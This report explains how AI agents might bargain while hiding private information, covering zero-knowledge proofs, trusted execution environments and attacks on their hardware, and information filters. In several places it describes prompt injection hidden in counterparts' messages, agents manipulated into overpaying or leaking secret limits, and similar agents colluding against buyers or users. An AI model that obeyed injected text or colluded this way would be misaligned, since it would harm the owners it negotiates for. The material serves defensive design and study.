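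In a price negotiation, the buyer could propose paying 60 and the seller could propose delivering the item at that price, without either having to reveal its limit. But the seller could also decline and hold out for 80. The method makes an agreement binding once both sides want it, while showing a cap in advance pressures the seller to accept a lower price. The method also assumes that something will enforce the plan, which in a real market would have to be an escrow or a court. One version of the training gives agents access to one another's decision rules, so an owner with secrets would need the other version, in which agents estimate those rules.

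### What a proof about a model covers

A buyer might want to prove that the model itself will keep to the cap, which is much harder than proving it for a short rule. Canetti and colleagues can prove a property in zero knowledge only if the designer already has an ordinary proof of reasonable length. That proof takes a few lines for a rule about prices, but for a large language model it would have to cover every conversation a seller could start, and nobody has produced one.

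Existing systems prove something narrower. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) says a proof of inference shows that a committed model produced a particular output from a particular input. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) presents such a system, designed to keep the model's parameters hidden while catching providers that secretly substitute a smaller model.

In a negotiation, the buyer could commit to its model and prompt at the start, then prove with each message that the committed model wrote it in response to the hidden prompt and the conversation so far. The seller would know that nobody had changed the agent halfway through, but not what the agent would do next. Even a proof that the prompt contains the words "never pay more than 60" would be weak evidence of that, like a redacted prompt that shows only that line.

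Testing can provide some evidence about how a model will behave on new inputs. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs that an auditor chooses. Because the owner commits first, it can't adapt the model to those inputs. If a seller used a similar method to run 300 randomly chosen negotiations, and the model kept to its cap in all of them, the seller could be 95 per cent confident that the model would exceed the cap in fewer than 1 per cent of such negotiations. But the failure rate could be much higher when a seller chooses its messages to break the cap.

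### What the proofs cost

Proving that a model's computation was done correctly takes far longer than running it. A proof system uses a special kind of whole-number arithmetic that AI chips are poorly suited to, and it has to account for every intermediate value in the network. Xia and colleagues collected the proving times that developers reported, but these are only a rough guide because the hardware and settings differ.

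| System | Model | Reported proving time |
|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 21.8 seconds per inference |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 0.69 to 0.94 seconds per token |
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 0.019 seconds per token |

A token is a word or part of a word. At DeepProve's rate, a negotiation in which the buyer's agent writes 600 tokens would take 7 to 9 minutes to prove, and that is for a model far smaller than those in the bargaining experiments. Checking the proof takes only a few seconds.

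If the figures in the last row are accurate, proofs would be fast enough for live bargaining with a much larger model, but the figures come from a company's blog post. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company labelled its benchmarks "alpha". As of 12 August 2026, outsiders could not rerun them, and the company had not said which proof system it used.

Estimates of proving time for the older systems vary widely. *DiFR* (2025) says zero-knowledge proofs require too much computation to be practical for language models, and cites an estimate that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer, plus 23 days for commitments. That estimate assumes a separate proof and a new commitment for every token. Xia and colleagues note that an owner can commit to a model's weights once and reuse the commitment, and that newer systems prove a whole answer at once. If zkLLM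 could prove a whole answer at once at its reported speed, the same answer would take about 13 minutes.

Other researchers are trying to speed up proof generation. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the proof by layer, so several machines can work on it at once. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) replaces some of the cryptography with weaker assumptions about how models differ. Its method takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for zkLLM on a model with 7 billion parameters. But each proof contains some of the model's weights and activations, so the counterpart sees a small part of what the owner wanted to hide.

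The provers that Xia and colleagues measured also round the model's numbers. An owner would have to use this rounded model in the negotiation, since a proof about it doesn't guarantee anything about the original. For a simple price cap, proving the short rule avoids all these drawbacks.

### Terms that the counterpart cannot see

A hidden rule can contain terms that the other side would have refused. Suppose a seller proves that, under its hidden rule, an honest buyer will never pay more than the item is worth to that buyer. The buyer might agree and then find that the rule removes the warranty from anyone who reports a high value. The proof would still be correct if it didn't count the warranty as part of the item's value.

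Canetti and colleagues give an example in which an employer offers a worker a hidden share of net revenue and proves that the pay will make her effort worthwhile. The worker eventually learns the total revenue and her own wage, but never her exact share or the employer's costs. Canetti and colleagues suggest that an employer could use such contracts to hire several people without letting them compare terms. A worker who knew that a colleague had a much larger share might refuse the contract.

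An agent that faces a hidden rule should therefore list everything it needs the other side to prove, including delivery, returns and what happens to the information it reports, and ask for proof that the rule contains no other terms. This works for standard contracts, but an agent may not think of every term that could hurt it. Some requirements, such as keeping to the spirit of a regulation, may also be impossible to state precisely enough to prove. Canetti and colleagues accept that someone may then have to read the rule itself.

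Their protocol also doesn't help a buyer choose between two sellers with hidden prices. Each seller can prove its offer is fair by some definition, but the buyer still won't know which offer is cheaper. Canetti and colleagues think other cryptographic methods could compare the offers and reveal only the better one, but they leave the details to future work.

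## Negotiating inside a sealed computing environment

A proof about a hidden rule covers only the properties the other side thought to ask about. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI*, imagine a buyer who gets proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds on very little petrol, expects a forklift and receives an elephant. They propose a sealed computing environment where two agents can show each other everything. The environment releases only their agreement, and if they don't reach one, it deletes whatever they said.

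The sealed environment is a trusted execution environment (TEE), hardware that runs a program in isolation. The processor encrypts the program's memory, so even the machine's operator should be unable to read or change what happens inside. It also issues an attestation, a certificate that shows outsiders which program it is running. To do this, it computes a fingerprint of the program at launch and signs it with a key that only a genuine chip should hold. Each agent's owner can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the program both sides agreed to use.

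A sealed computing environment adds much less computing time than a zero-knowledge proof, which can take minutes for one answer from a language model. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) cites a benchmark in which the sealed environment slowed Nvidia's Hopper chips by no more than 7 per cent.

### The disclosure paradox

The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a buyer cannot judge what a piece of information is worth without seeing it, but has no reason to pay after seeing it. The seller cannot take the information back. A non-disclosure agreement helps only if the seller can discover misuse, prove it and afford to sue. Stephenson and colleagues cite Dushnitsky and Shaver, who studied 1,600 start-ups and found that many partnerships with investors never form because entrepreneurs fear imitation.

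Suppose an invention would be worth 0.8 with a buyer's investment, on a scale where the best possible invention is worth 1. Without the buyer, the seller could earn 40 per cent of that, or 0.32. If the seller reveals the invention, the buyer can take it without paying, leaving the seller with nothing. The seller therefore keeps it secret and earns 0.32, the buyer earns nothing, and the remaining 0.48 is lost. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

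Stephenson and colleagues solve it with a protocol in five steps:

1. The seller learns what its invention is worth.
2. Each side decides whether to send an agent into the TEE. If either refuses, the seller keeps its secret as before.
3. The buyer gives its agent a budget. The seller gives its agent as much of the invention as the hardware can safely protect.
4. Inside the TEE, the seller's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent. They bargain over a price, and each then accepts or exits.
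5. If both accept, the TEE sends the invention to the buyer and the payment to the seller. If either exits, it deletes the session.

The model assumes that the agents reach the Nash bargaining solution, so each side gets what it would have had without a deal plus half of the extra gain from the deal. If the seller could realise a fraction α₀ of the value on its own, its share is (1 + α₀)/2. In the example, the seller's share is 0.7, the price is 0.56, and each side is 0.24 better off than it would have been without a deal.

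*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) describes a related proposal, the Information Bazaar, in which the buyer's language model inspects information and decides whether to buy it. This protects the seller only if a model that declines to buy cannot pass on what it read.

### What the seal does not prevent

Sealing stops the buyer from using the invention after failed talks, but it does not by itself stop either agent from using what it learns during the talks. If the buyer's agent in the running case reveals its limit of 100 inside a TEE, the seller's agent can hold out for 99. The TEE will then release a price of 99 and delete the conversation that led to it.

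The program needs a fixed rule for dividing the gain, such as a price halfway between the two sides' limits. Because the attestation covers the whole program, both owners can check the rule before they send in any secrets. A fixed rule also prevents an agent from choosing to exit, which it could otherwise do to tell its owner something about the other side's limit.

A rule for dividing the gain still depends on honest inputs. The seller's agent cannot show a better invention than it has, but an owner can still misstate its reservation price. Some worthwhile deals will therefore fail, as they do with sealed prices. The TEE can help if the owners have evidence to show. For example, a seller could let the program read audited accounts that it would never hand to a customer.

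In *NDAI*, both sides know that the seller could realise 40 per cent alone. If the seller could persuade the buyer's agent that the figure was 60 per cent, the seller's share would rise to 0.8 and the price to 0.64.

A seller with a cost of 40 could also infer from a midpoint price of 70 that the buyer's limit was 100. If the buyer and seller will trade again, the program could instead draw the price at random between the seller's cost and the buyer's limit. The average price would still be 70, but a seller that saw a price of 70 would know for certain only that the buyer's limit was at least 70.

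A buyer can commit to a low price by limiting its agent's budget. Suppose the buyer of the invention worth 0.8 gives its agent only 0.40. The seller does better to accept this than to refuse and keep 0.32, and the buyer gains 0.40 instead of 0.24. Stephenson and colleagues reply that the seller could offer less of the invention. At a share of 0.7, a part worth 0.571 sells for 0.40, and the seller can realise another 0.091 from the rest. The buyer then gains only 0.171, less than the 0.24 it would have gained without the low budget. But a seller may be unable to sell part of an invention that is a single formula. The program could also require the buyer to reveal its budget.

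### Agents that make mistakes

If the buyer's agent sometimes offers the wrong price, a budget also limits how much it can overpay. The seller's agent rejects any offer below the agreed share.

Suppose the seller's share is 0.7, inventions are equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, and the budget is 0.7, the correct price for the best invention. The agent's error is equally likely to be anywhere between −*E* and *E*. With the payoffs Stephenson and colleagues use, the buyer gains on average as long as *E* is below about 0.36, slightly more than the average correct price of 0.35. Without a budget, the limit would be 0.30. The budget helps more when the seller's share is smaller. At a share of 0.6, it raises the limit from 0.4 to 0.6.

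Half of all deals still fail, because the seller's agent refuses every underpayment, even one that would benefit the seller. When the correct price is 0.56, for example, the seller would gain from anything above 0.32, but its agent refuses 0.40. Accepting it would give the buyer a reason to make its agent underpay on purpose.

The model treats errors as random, but a counterpart's agent might talk a language model into overpaying. The budget limits this loss too, although the owner may never find out what went wrong because the conversation record stays sealed.

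### Credible forgetting

Schlegel and Sun study deletion as a strategic move. They imagine a pill that makes a player forget chosen facts, and the other players can see that the player has taken it. People cannot forget on demand, but an owner can give a secret to a separate copy of a language model and then delete that copy. The other side also needs assurance that no further copy exists, which the trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to provide.

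One of their examples is a shop that sells the same customer one item a day for two days. The customer's value for the item is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 and is the same on both days. If the shop remembers a sale, it will raise its price the next day, so the customer has a reason not to buy on the first day. In equilibrium, the shop charges 0.3 on the first day, and on the second day it charges 0.6 if the customer bought and 0.3 otherwise. Only customers with values of at least 0.6 buy on the first day, and the shop earns 0.45 on average over the two days. If the shop forgets the customer overnight, it charges 0.5 each day and earns 0.5 on average.

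When the shop forgets, the customer's average gain over the two days falls from 0.325 to 0.25, because the shop no longer has to offer a low price to tempt a wary customer. An agent should therefore not assume that it benefits from a counterpart's promise to forget.

Forgetting can also make a bargainer more obstinate. In Abreu and Gul's model, each side waits to see whether the other will give in. Schlegel and Sun describe a rug buyer who keeps forgetting how long the haggling has lasted and always repeats the same low offer. The seller sees that waiting will not change the buyer's mind and gives in. If the seller could also forget, both might hold out, as two agents can when each refuses to look at the other's commitments.

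Forgetting is most useful for joint disclosure. Schlegel and Sun suggest that generals from two hostile countries could inspect each other's bases, negotiate, and then forget what they saw. In the earlier war example, this would let a strong country prove its strength without exposing its weak point. The inspectors would have to forget the weak point even if the talks succeeded, because the weakness would still be there afterwards.

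A seller could inspect a buyer's agent in the same way. The seller's testing program would run inside the TEE, read the agent's prompt and weights, and try to break the price cap of 60. The TEE would release only whether the cap had held, so the seller would not learn the buyer's value of 100 or any phrase that made the model misbehave. A pass would show only that the cap had held in the tests that were run.

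### How valuable a secret the hardware can protect

A company that runs a TEE might break into it. Stephenson and colleagues therefore suggest splitting a secret among TEEs from different providers, so that at least *k* of them must collude to read it. Suppose each colluder has a chance *p* of leaving evidence that exposes the group, independently of the others. All *k* escape detection with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. Each then gets an equal part of the secret's value ω, but if anyone detects the breach, each pays a penalty *C*. Collusion does not pay if:

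(1 − *p*)^*k* × ω/*k* ≤ (1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*) × *C*

The most valuable secret that the arrangement can protect is therefore:

ω = *C* × *k*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*)/(1 − *p*)^*k*

If *k* is 3 and *p* is 0.5, the colluders escape detection one time in eight, and the limit is 3 × (7/8)/(1/8) = 21 times the penalty. The main text of *NDAI* prints this threshold next to an inequality that does not match it, because the inequality uses *p*^*k* as the chance of detection. That would put the limit at 3/7 of the penalty.

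A detection rate of 0.5 is generous. For a rough estimate, Stephenson and colleagues assume a rate of 0.005 per breach. They also assume that larger conspiracies attract more attention, which gives three colluders a 4.4 per cent chance of being detected. If detection would cost each provider about $7.5 billion in lost business, the limit is about $1 billion. If breaches were detected independently, the chance would be 1.5 per cent and the limit about $340 million.

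Either sum is far more than most negotiations are worth. But a breach could expose the secrets from every negotiation on the same machines, so the limit applies to their combined value. If one invention is worth more than the limit, the seller should disclose only part of it.

### Attacks on the hardware

The penalty deters a provider only if somebody notices the breach, and recent attacks have left few traces. Several need only control of the server's software, which a cloud provider already has. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed one such attack on AMD servers (Tom's Hardware, *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*). It let a malicious host read protected memory and forge attestations, and it worked every time. AMD issued firmware updates. In September, XCA's *Mior* (2026) described another software-only attack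 on AMD's protection, with similar results.

Owners can require updated firmware, but on some chips they can no longer be sure it is running. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows how an attacker can extract the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's first generation of these processors. The attacker could then sign a false report that the firmware is current.

Other attacks need physical access. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes one that uses a circuit board costing less than $200. An attacker who controls the server's software and can briefly open the machine can make the processor read out-of-date data as if it were current. On Intel's system, the researchers read a victim's memory without leaving a sign of tampering and could make their own virtual machine pass attestation as a trusted one. The effect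 on AMD's system was more limited. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, no simple software patch is possible, and both companies consider physical attacks outside the scope of their products' protection. AMD took the same position on the earlier attack described in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and planned no fix.

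Even a genuine attestation may describe a different machine from the one that receives the client's data. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attacks that divert a connection, so that the client verifies a legitimate server but sends its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented these attacks.

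The choice of host therefore matters, because a seller that hosts the TEE has the access that most of these attacks require. In the running case, a seller that knew the buyer's limit could raise the price by as much as 30. If prices are in dollars, the seller would recover the cost of a $200 board after seven such deals.

A neutral data centre is safer, provided the buyer can verify that the machine is there. The MEV Letter describes a protocol that adds a certificate from the data-centre operator to the chip maker's. Stephenson and colleagues also recommend such a "proof of cloud". Splitting the secret among providers helps less if they all use chips with the same flaw.

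### Whether agents act on the protection

Secure hardware also achieves little if the agents inside don't trust it. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) first tried sealed negotiations in Diplomacy, a board game in which players form alliances. They expected language-model players to form more alliances if failed talks stayed secret. Instead, the players exchanged fewer messages and formed fewer, weaker alliances.

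Bottazzi and Park suspected that the agents could not tell whether their environment was safe. They tested ten models as sellers of ten inventions under four conditions, running each combination five times, for 2,000 runs in total. In each run, a buyer's agent asked for the full technical details, and another model scored the seller's reply from 0 (revealed nothing) to 1 (revealed everything).

In one condition, the prompt told the seller's agent that it was not in a TEE and that its messages might leak. In the others, the prompt told the agent that it was in a TEE. In two of these, the agent also had to request an attestation, which either passed or failed.

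| Model | Told there is no TEE | Told there is a TEE | Attestation passed | Attestation failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.587 | 0.894 | 0.926 | 0.437 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.307 | 0.528 | 0.791 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.237 | 0.640 | 0.091 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.185 | 0.211 | 0.250 | 0.126 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.294 | 0.569 | 0.163 | 0.010 |
| GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.750 | 0.219 | 0.009 |
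| Average of all ten | 0.303 | 0.445 | 0.468 | 0.091 |

An unsupported claim of security raised average disclosure by 0.142, and a passed attestation added only 0.023. The effect of attestation varied widely between models, with seven disclosing more after a pass and three disclosing less. Without GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average increase from attestation would have been about 0.15.

GPT-4o revealed nothing in at least half of the runs in which the attestation passed. It may have become suspicious, or it may have reported the result of the check and left disclosing the invention for a later message. The experiment scored only one reply, so it cannot show which sales would have failed.

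All ten models disclosed less after a failed attestation than after a passed one. However, GPT-5.2 still revealed 44 per cent of the details after a failed attestation, and half of the models revealed less than that even after a passed one.

The experiment only simulated a TEE, and the attestation was a few lines of text that the experimenters wrote. A dishonest host could write the same lines, so the owner's software should check the attestation from outside and send the secret only if the check succeeds. The agent would then not have to judge the hardware, but its owner would still have to make sure that it was willing to reveal information. Claude Opus 4.6 revealed only a quarter of what it could have, even after the attestation passed.

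## Giving the negotiating agent less to reveal

A sealed environment protects the secrets an agent brings into it, but an owner can also withhold those secrets from the agent. If the buyer in the running case tells its agent only that it may pay at most 60, no question or inspection can make the agent reveal that the item is worth 100 to the buyer.

### An agent that knows only its cap

Schelling's negotiator gained bargaining power because a board had authorised only a limited sum. An AI agent with limited knowledge has the further advantage that its owner can show the seller the whole prompt, unredacted. The seller can then check that no hidden line cancels the spending cap.

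The drawback is that the agent loses every deal with a seller whose cost is between 60 and 100. Suppose the seller's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 100. An agent that knew the value of 100, kept it secret and always split the gain evenly would gain 20 on average. With a cap of 60, half of the sales fail. Those sales would have given the buyer 10 each on average, so the buyer loses an average of 5 per negotiation, as does the seller.

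The remaining sales are cheaper for the buyer. If the seller always charges the full 60, the buyer gains 40 from each sale instead of an average of 30. This adds 5 per negotiation, which exactly makes up for the lost sales.

| What the buyer's agent knows and shows | Sales that succeed | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the value and keeps it secret | All | 20 |
| Knows only the cap, and the seller charges 60 | Half | 20 |
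| Knows only the cap, and they split the gain below 60 evenly | Half | 25 |
| Reveals the value to a seller that takes the whole gain | All | 0 |

The result depends on sellers' likely costs. If they ranged from 50 to 100, a buyer with a cap of 60 would gain an average of 8 when sellers charge the full cap, compared with 12.5 with an agent that kept the value secret. An owner that knows little about the market can therefore lose a lot by setting a low cap.

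The agent still has one secret, the price limit it was given. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) includes a test in which an agent offers a used car for $15,000. The owner tells it to accept no less than $12,000 and not to reveal this minimum, and the buyer immediately asks for the lowest price it would take. If the owner gave the agent a minimum of $13,000 instead, the owner would lose some sales, but the agent could not reveal the owner's real minimum.

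The agent's offers could also give away its limit. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has a secret budget of $3,000 for an insurance premium and offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The second increase is 40 per cent of the first. If the increases kept shrinking at that rate, the offers would level off at about $3,017, so the insurer can make a good guess at the budget. The paper's remedy is to make the offers partly random, which reduced the accuracy of such guesses by 43 to 50 per cent while 90.4 per cent of negotiations still succeeded. An agent that knows only a cap of 60 might give away the 60 this way, but its offers would not converge on 100.

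### Asking for more authority

The agent could recover some of the lost deals by asking its owner to raise the cap. But if the seller knows this, it has a reason to refuse 60 even when 60 would cover its cost. Suppose the owner responds to a refusal either by raising the cap to 80 or by ending the talks. A seller with a cost of 40 gains 20 by accepting 60, or 40 by selling at 80. It will refuse 60 if it thinks the owner is more than 50 per cent likely to raise the cap. If it can still sell at 60 after the owner declines to raise the cap, the seller loses only time by refusing.

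A safer rule is to raise the cap only for a seller that can prove its cost is above 60, so a seller with a cost of 40 could not qualify. The owner might then pay a qualifying seller its cost plus 5, up to a price of 100. If every seller can prove its cost, this raises the buyer's average gain from 20 to about 27.7. A seller with a cost of 70 would learn only that the item is worth at least 75 to the buyer.

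### Separating the data from the conversation

For more complicated tasks, an agent may need more private information than a price cap. The owner can then split the system into one component that holds the private data and another that talks to the counterpart.

In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) put two filters around the component that talks to the counterpart. The first makes the user's data less precise before that component receives it. For example, a home address becomes "departing from the Paris area", and a list of medicines becomes a food allergy if the task only concerns meals. This filter never reads the counterpart's messages, so nothing the counterpart writes can make it release more.

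The second filter uses a language model to convert incoming messages into a fixed set of fields, such as price per night and star rating. An ordinary program then deletes anything that doesn't fit those fields. The filter also replaces names with labels such as "hotel_1", because a seller could hide instructions in a name.

Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the filters against 864 attacks in travel, property and insurance. With GPT-5 as the assistant, the filters cut the success rate of privacy attacks from 84 to 10 per cent, and of attempts to manipulate the assistant from 60 to 3 per cent. The assistant did its tasks at least as well as before.

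In the running case, the second filter would let through a price of 85 and delete a claim that another customer is waiting. But it would also delete a genuine proof that the seller cannot go below 85, unless the owner had included a field for it. The buyer's agent would then not see the seller's commitment. This could help the buyer if the seller knew about the filter in advance, but otherwise they could both lose the sale.

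Dividing a system into several agents creates internal messages that can also leak. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) compares eight software frameworks for building such systems. The rate of unauthorised disclosure ranged from 0.29 per cent with Google ADK to 43.38 per cent with AutoGen. Most of it occurred in the data that agents exchanged with their tools, and much less in what users saw. A seller could find these leaks by inspecting the system's logs, but not from the buyer's messages alone.

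In 50 scenarios from *AgentLeak* (2026), agents completed only 35 to 65 per cent of their tasks when they could not share any sensitive data with one another. The paper recommends that frameworks let agents share only the fields each task needs.

### Coarse signals about price

An owner can also reveal a fact less precisely. In the price negotiations that Erdogan and colleagues studied, some agents learned from a verifier only that there was a price profitable to both sides.

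Suppose the seller in the running case makes one final offer and treats the buyer's limit as equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 140. With a cost of 40, its best price is 90. If a verifier confirms that a profitable price exists, the seller can rule out limits below 40. Its best price is still 90, because it could never have sold profitably to buyers with those limits. The chance of a sale at that price rises from 36 to 50 per cent only because the seller has ruled out those buyers.

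Other coarse facts do change the price. The table assumes that the seller reads nothing into the buyer's choice of which fact to prove.

| What the seller learns | Seller's best price | Gain for the buyer with a limit of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 10 |
| A profitable price exists | 90 | 10 |
| The buyer's limit is at most 110 | 75 | 25 |
| The buyer's limit is at least 100 | 100 | 0 |

An agent negotiating several terms can reveal a ranking of its priorities instead of exact values. This led to larger total gains for some of the models that Erdogan and colleagues tested.

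*Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2026) describes a game in which two players divide a set of items. Each has a private outside offer and can attach a truthful signal to any proposal, showing whether the outside offer is above or below a fixed threshold. The researchers used the game to test a method for computing equilibria. They didn't compare the players' payoffs with and without the signal, so the experiment doesn't show whether disclosure benefits a player.

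Even when a seller can prove only one yes-or-no fact, silence can reveal the answer. Suppose half of all sellers have a rival offer of 55, and the other half have no rival offer and would accept as little as their cost of 40. The buyer pays the midpoint between 100 and its estimate of the least the seller would accept. If no seller can prove anything, every seller gets 73.75. If sellers can prove a rival offer of at least 50, those with one prove it and get 77.5. The buyer then knows that silent sellers have no such offer and pays them 70.

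### When part of the information is enough

In the war example, a country that could prove its army's strength without revealing the army's weak point would not need conditional disclosure. DiGiovanni and Clifton explain that this works because a peaceful division of the territory depends only on the army's strength. The country gains nothing by lying about the weak point, and the other country can make an acceptable offer without knowing where the weak point is.

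Agents that can make conditional commitments can reach an efficient outcome with only partial disclosure if none of them gains by lying about what remains hidden. DiGiovanni and Clifton know of no general test for when this condition holds.

The warranty discussed earlier, which is worth 25 to the buyer and costs the seller 5, is a commercial example. To decide whether to include it, the parties only need to know whether the buyer values it at more than 5. If the seller adds a fixed 5 to the price for the warranty, the buyer can honestly say yes or no without revealing that it is worth 25. If the seller adds 15, buyers that value the warranty between 5 and 15 will decline it, and some of the possible gain is lost. If the charge increases with the value a buyer reports, buyers have a reason to understate it.

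The price of the item itself is harder to set this way, because a price both sides would accept has to lie between their limits.

### How coarse answers add up

Several vague answers can reveal an exact figure. Suppose a seller knows that the buyer's limit is between 60 and 140 and can ask yes-or-no questions about it.

| Question | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| Is it at least 100? | Yes | 100 to 140 |
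| Is it at least 120? | No | 100 to 120 |
| Is it at least 110? | No | 100 to 110 |
| Is it at least 105? | No | 100 to 105 |

Each answer halves the range, so three more questions would narrow it to less than 1.

A verifier that reports only whether a deal is possible can still reveal the buyer's limit if the seller can submit one false cost after another, just as a buyer can find a hidden price by repeatedly testing offers against it. The verifier should therefore either confirm that the reported cost is true or answer only once.

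Adding random errors to the answers is not enough if the seller can ask repeatedly and average the answers. If each answer has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10, the average of 100 answers has an error of only about 1. The owner can prevent this by choosing one random error for each secret and using it every time.

Someone may also work out a secret by combining answers from different agents, even if no single agent reveals it. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) studies this problem. For example, a company's delivery agent might mention that it needs a part by Friday, while its accounts agent mentions that 100 is left in the budget. Agents that tried to anticipate what a questioner was after leaked less, but they also became less useful for harmless requests. Agents that consulted one another before answering balanced secrecy and usefulness better.

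### Similarity scores

A single number can also help agents cooperate without showing each other their programs. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues analyse games in which each player submits a decision rule that takes as input a score for how different the players' rules are.

One example has the same payoffs as Tennenholtz's disk-sharing game. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each player chooses a threshold and receives a score, which is the difference between the two thresholds plus a random error. The error is drawn separately for each player and is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A player cooperates if its score is no higher than its threshold.

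If both players choose a threshold of 1, they always cooperate and get 3 each. Suppose one lowers its threshold to 0.9 so that it can defect more often. The difference of 0.1 raises both players' scores, so the first player now defects 20 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. The first player gains 0.2 from its own defections but loses 0.3 from the other's, so it gets 2.9 instead of 3. Neither player therefore has a reason to lower its threshold.

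Oesterheld and colleagues prove that even a score of 0 or 1 can support the same cooperative outcomes as fully readable programs. The score is 0 if both players submit the expected rules and 1 otherwise. Each expected rule takes its cooperative action after a 0 and punishes the other player after a 1. The players do not have to read each other's rules, but someone has to compute the score honestly, and Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using a mediator.

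A precise score can reveal a player's rule. Without random error, a player with a threshold of 0.5 that saw a difference of 0.25 would know that the other player's threshold was either 0.25 or 0.75. A second comparison, from a threshold of 0.6, would show which one it was. Similarity is also harder to define for a buyer and a seller than for two players in the same role.

Language models respond to such scores, but not always sensibly. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a similarity score before a Prisoner's Dilemma. Six models always defected at a score of 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 per cent but never at 100.

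Kundu and colleagues then told five of the models where the score came from. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognised that a score based on coin tosses or die rolls meant nothing, and even they sometimes cooperated when such a score reached 100 per cent. A seller could exploit this by showing the buyer's agent an invented score, so the owner's software should accept scores only from a source the owner trusts.

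### Partly readable programs

Duclaux and colleagues vary how much programs can learn about each other. Each program receives a list of the programs it might be facing, with a probability for each. It adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold that they call its caution. The transparency level is the share of uncertainty about the counterpart's identity that the list removes.

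In experiments with eight short programs, cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency rose. When programs required a probability of at least 80 per cent and the information described how their counterparts behaved, both programs defected in every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. When programs required a probability of 50 per cent, a transparency of 0.14 was enough, or 0.07 if the information described the source code instead. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate.

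If the same pattern held for bargaining agents, disclosing slightly more might have no effect, or it might make cooperation possible. But the results cover only a few simple programs. Partial information also weakens a program's protection against exploitation. If the proof-searching program described earlier receives only probabilities, it may cooperate with a program that merely resembles a cooperative one.

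**Cooperation between two agents can harm a third party.** Duclaux and colleagues fear collusion among agents that check one another, and it could also arise in a market. If two sellers with costs of 40 compete for the buyer in the running case, each has a reason to undercut the other until the price is close to 40. If their programs can recognise each other well enough to keep both prices at 99, the buyer's gain falls from nearly 60 to 1. Kundu and colleagues also warn that similar agents might collude against users. A buyer may therefore want sellers' agents to be transparent to it but not to one another.

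### An inspector that reports one finding

In the war example, the inspectors work for the first country, so that country learns everything they see. An independent inspector could examine both the army and the weak point and report only that the army is strong. Similarly, an inspector could read the buyer's entire agent and tell the seller only that the agent will not pay more than its cap of 60.

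The seller has to trust the inspector not to approve an agent that isn't bound. Suppose the seller thinks one agent in ten is bound, and that honest inspectors are always right but corrupt ones approve every agent. As in the earlier example of an imperfect inspection tool, the seller accepts 60 if it thinks the buyer is more than one-third likely to be bound. An approval is then enough to make the seller accept 60 only if fewer than about 22 per cent of inspectors are corrupt.

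The buyer has to trust the inspector not to reveal the value of 100. If the cap is firm, a leak does no harm in this sale, and the inspection raises the buyer's gain from 30 to 40. But if the buyer needs another item next month and has no cap for it, a leak could reduce its gain on that purchase from 30 to 5. The inspection is then worthwhile only if the chance of a leak is below 40 per cent.

An inspector paid by the buyer has a reason to approve the agent, and one paid by the seller has a reason to pass on what it learns. The two sides could choose the inspector jointly and require a deposit that it forfeits for a false approval or a leak. A false approval is easier to detect than a leak, because a seller can sometimes refuse an offer of 60 and see whether the agent pays more. A leaked limit may show up only as a slightly worse price in a later deal.

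Even a one-word report can carry a hidden message. If the inspector may deliver it at any minute within an hour, its choice of minute can signal one of 60 values. For a limit between 0 and 140, this could tell the seller the figure to within about 2.3. The parties should therefore fix the wording and the delivery time before the inspector sees the agent.
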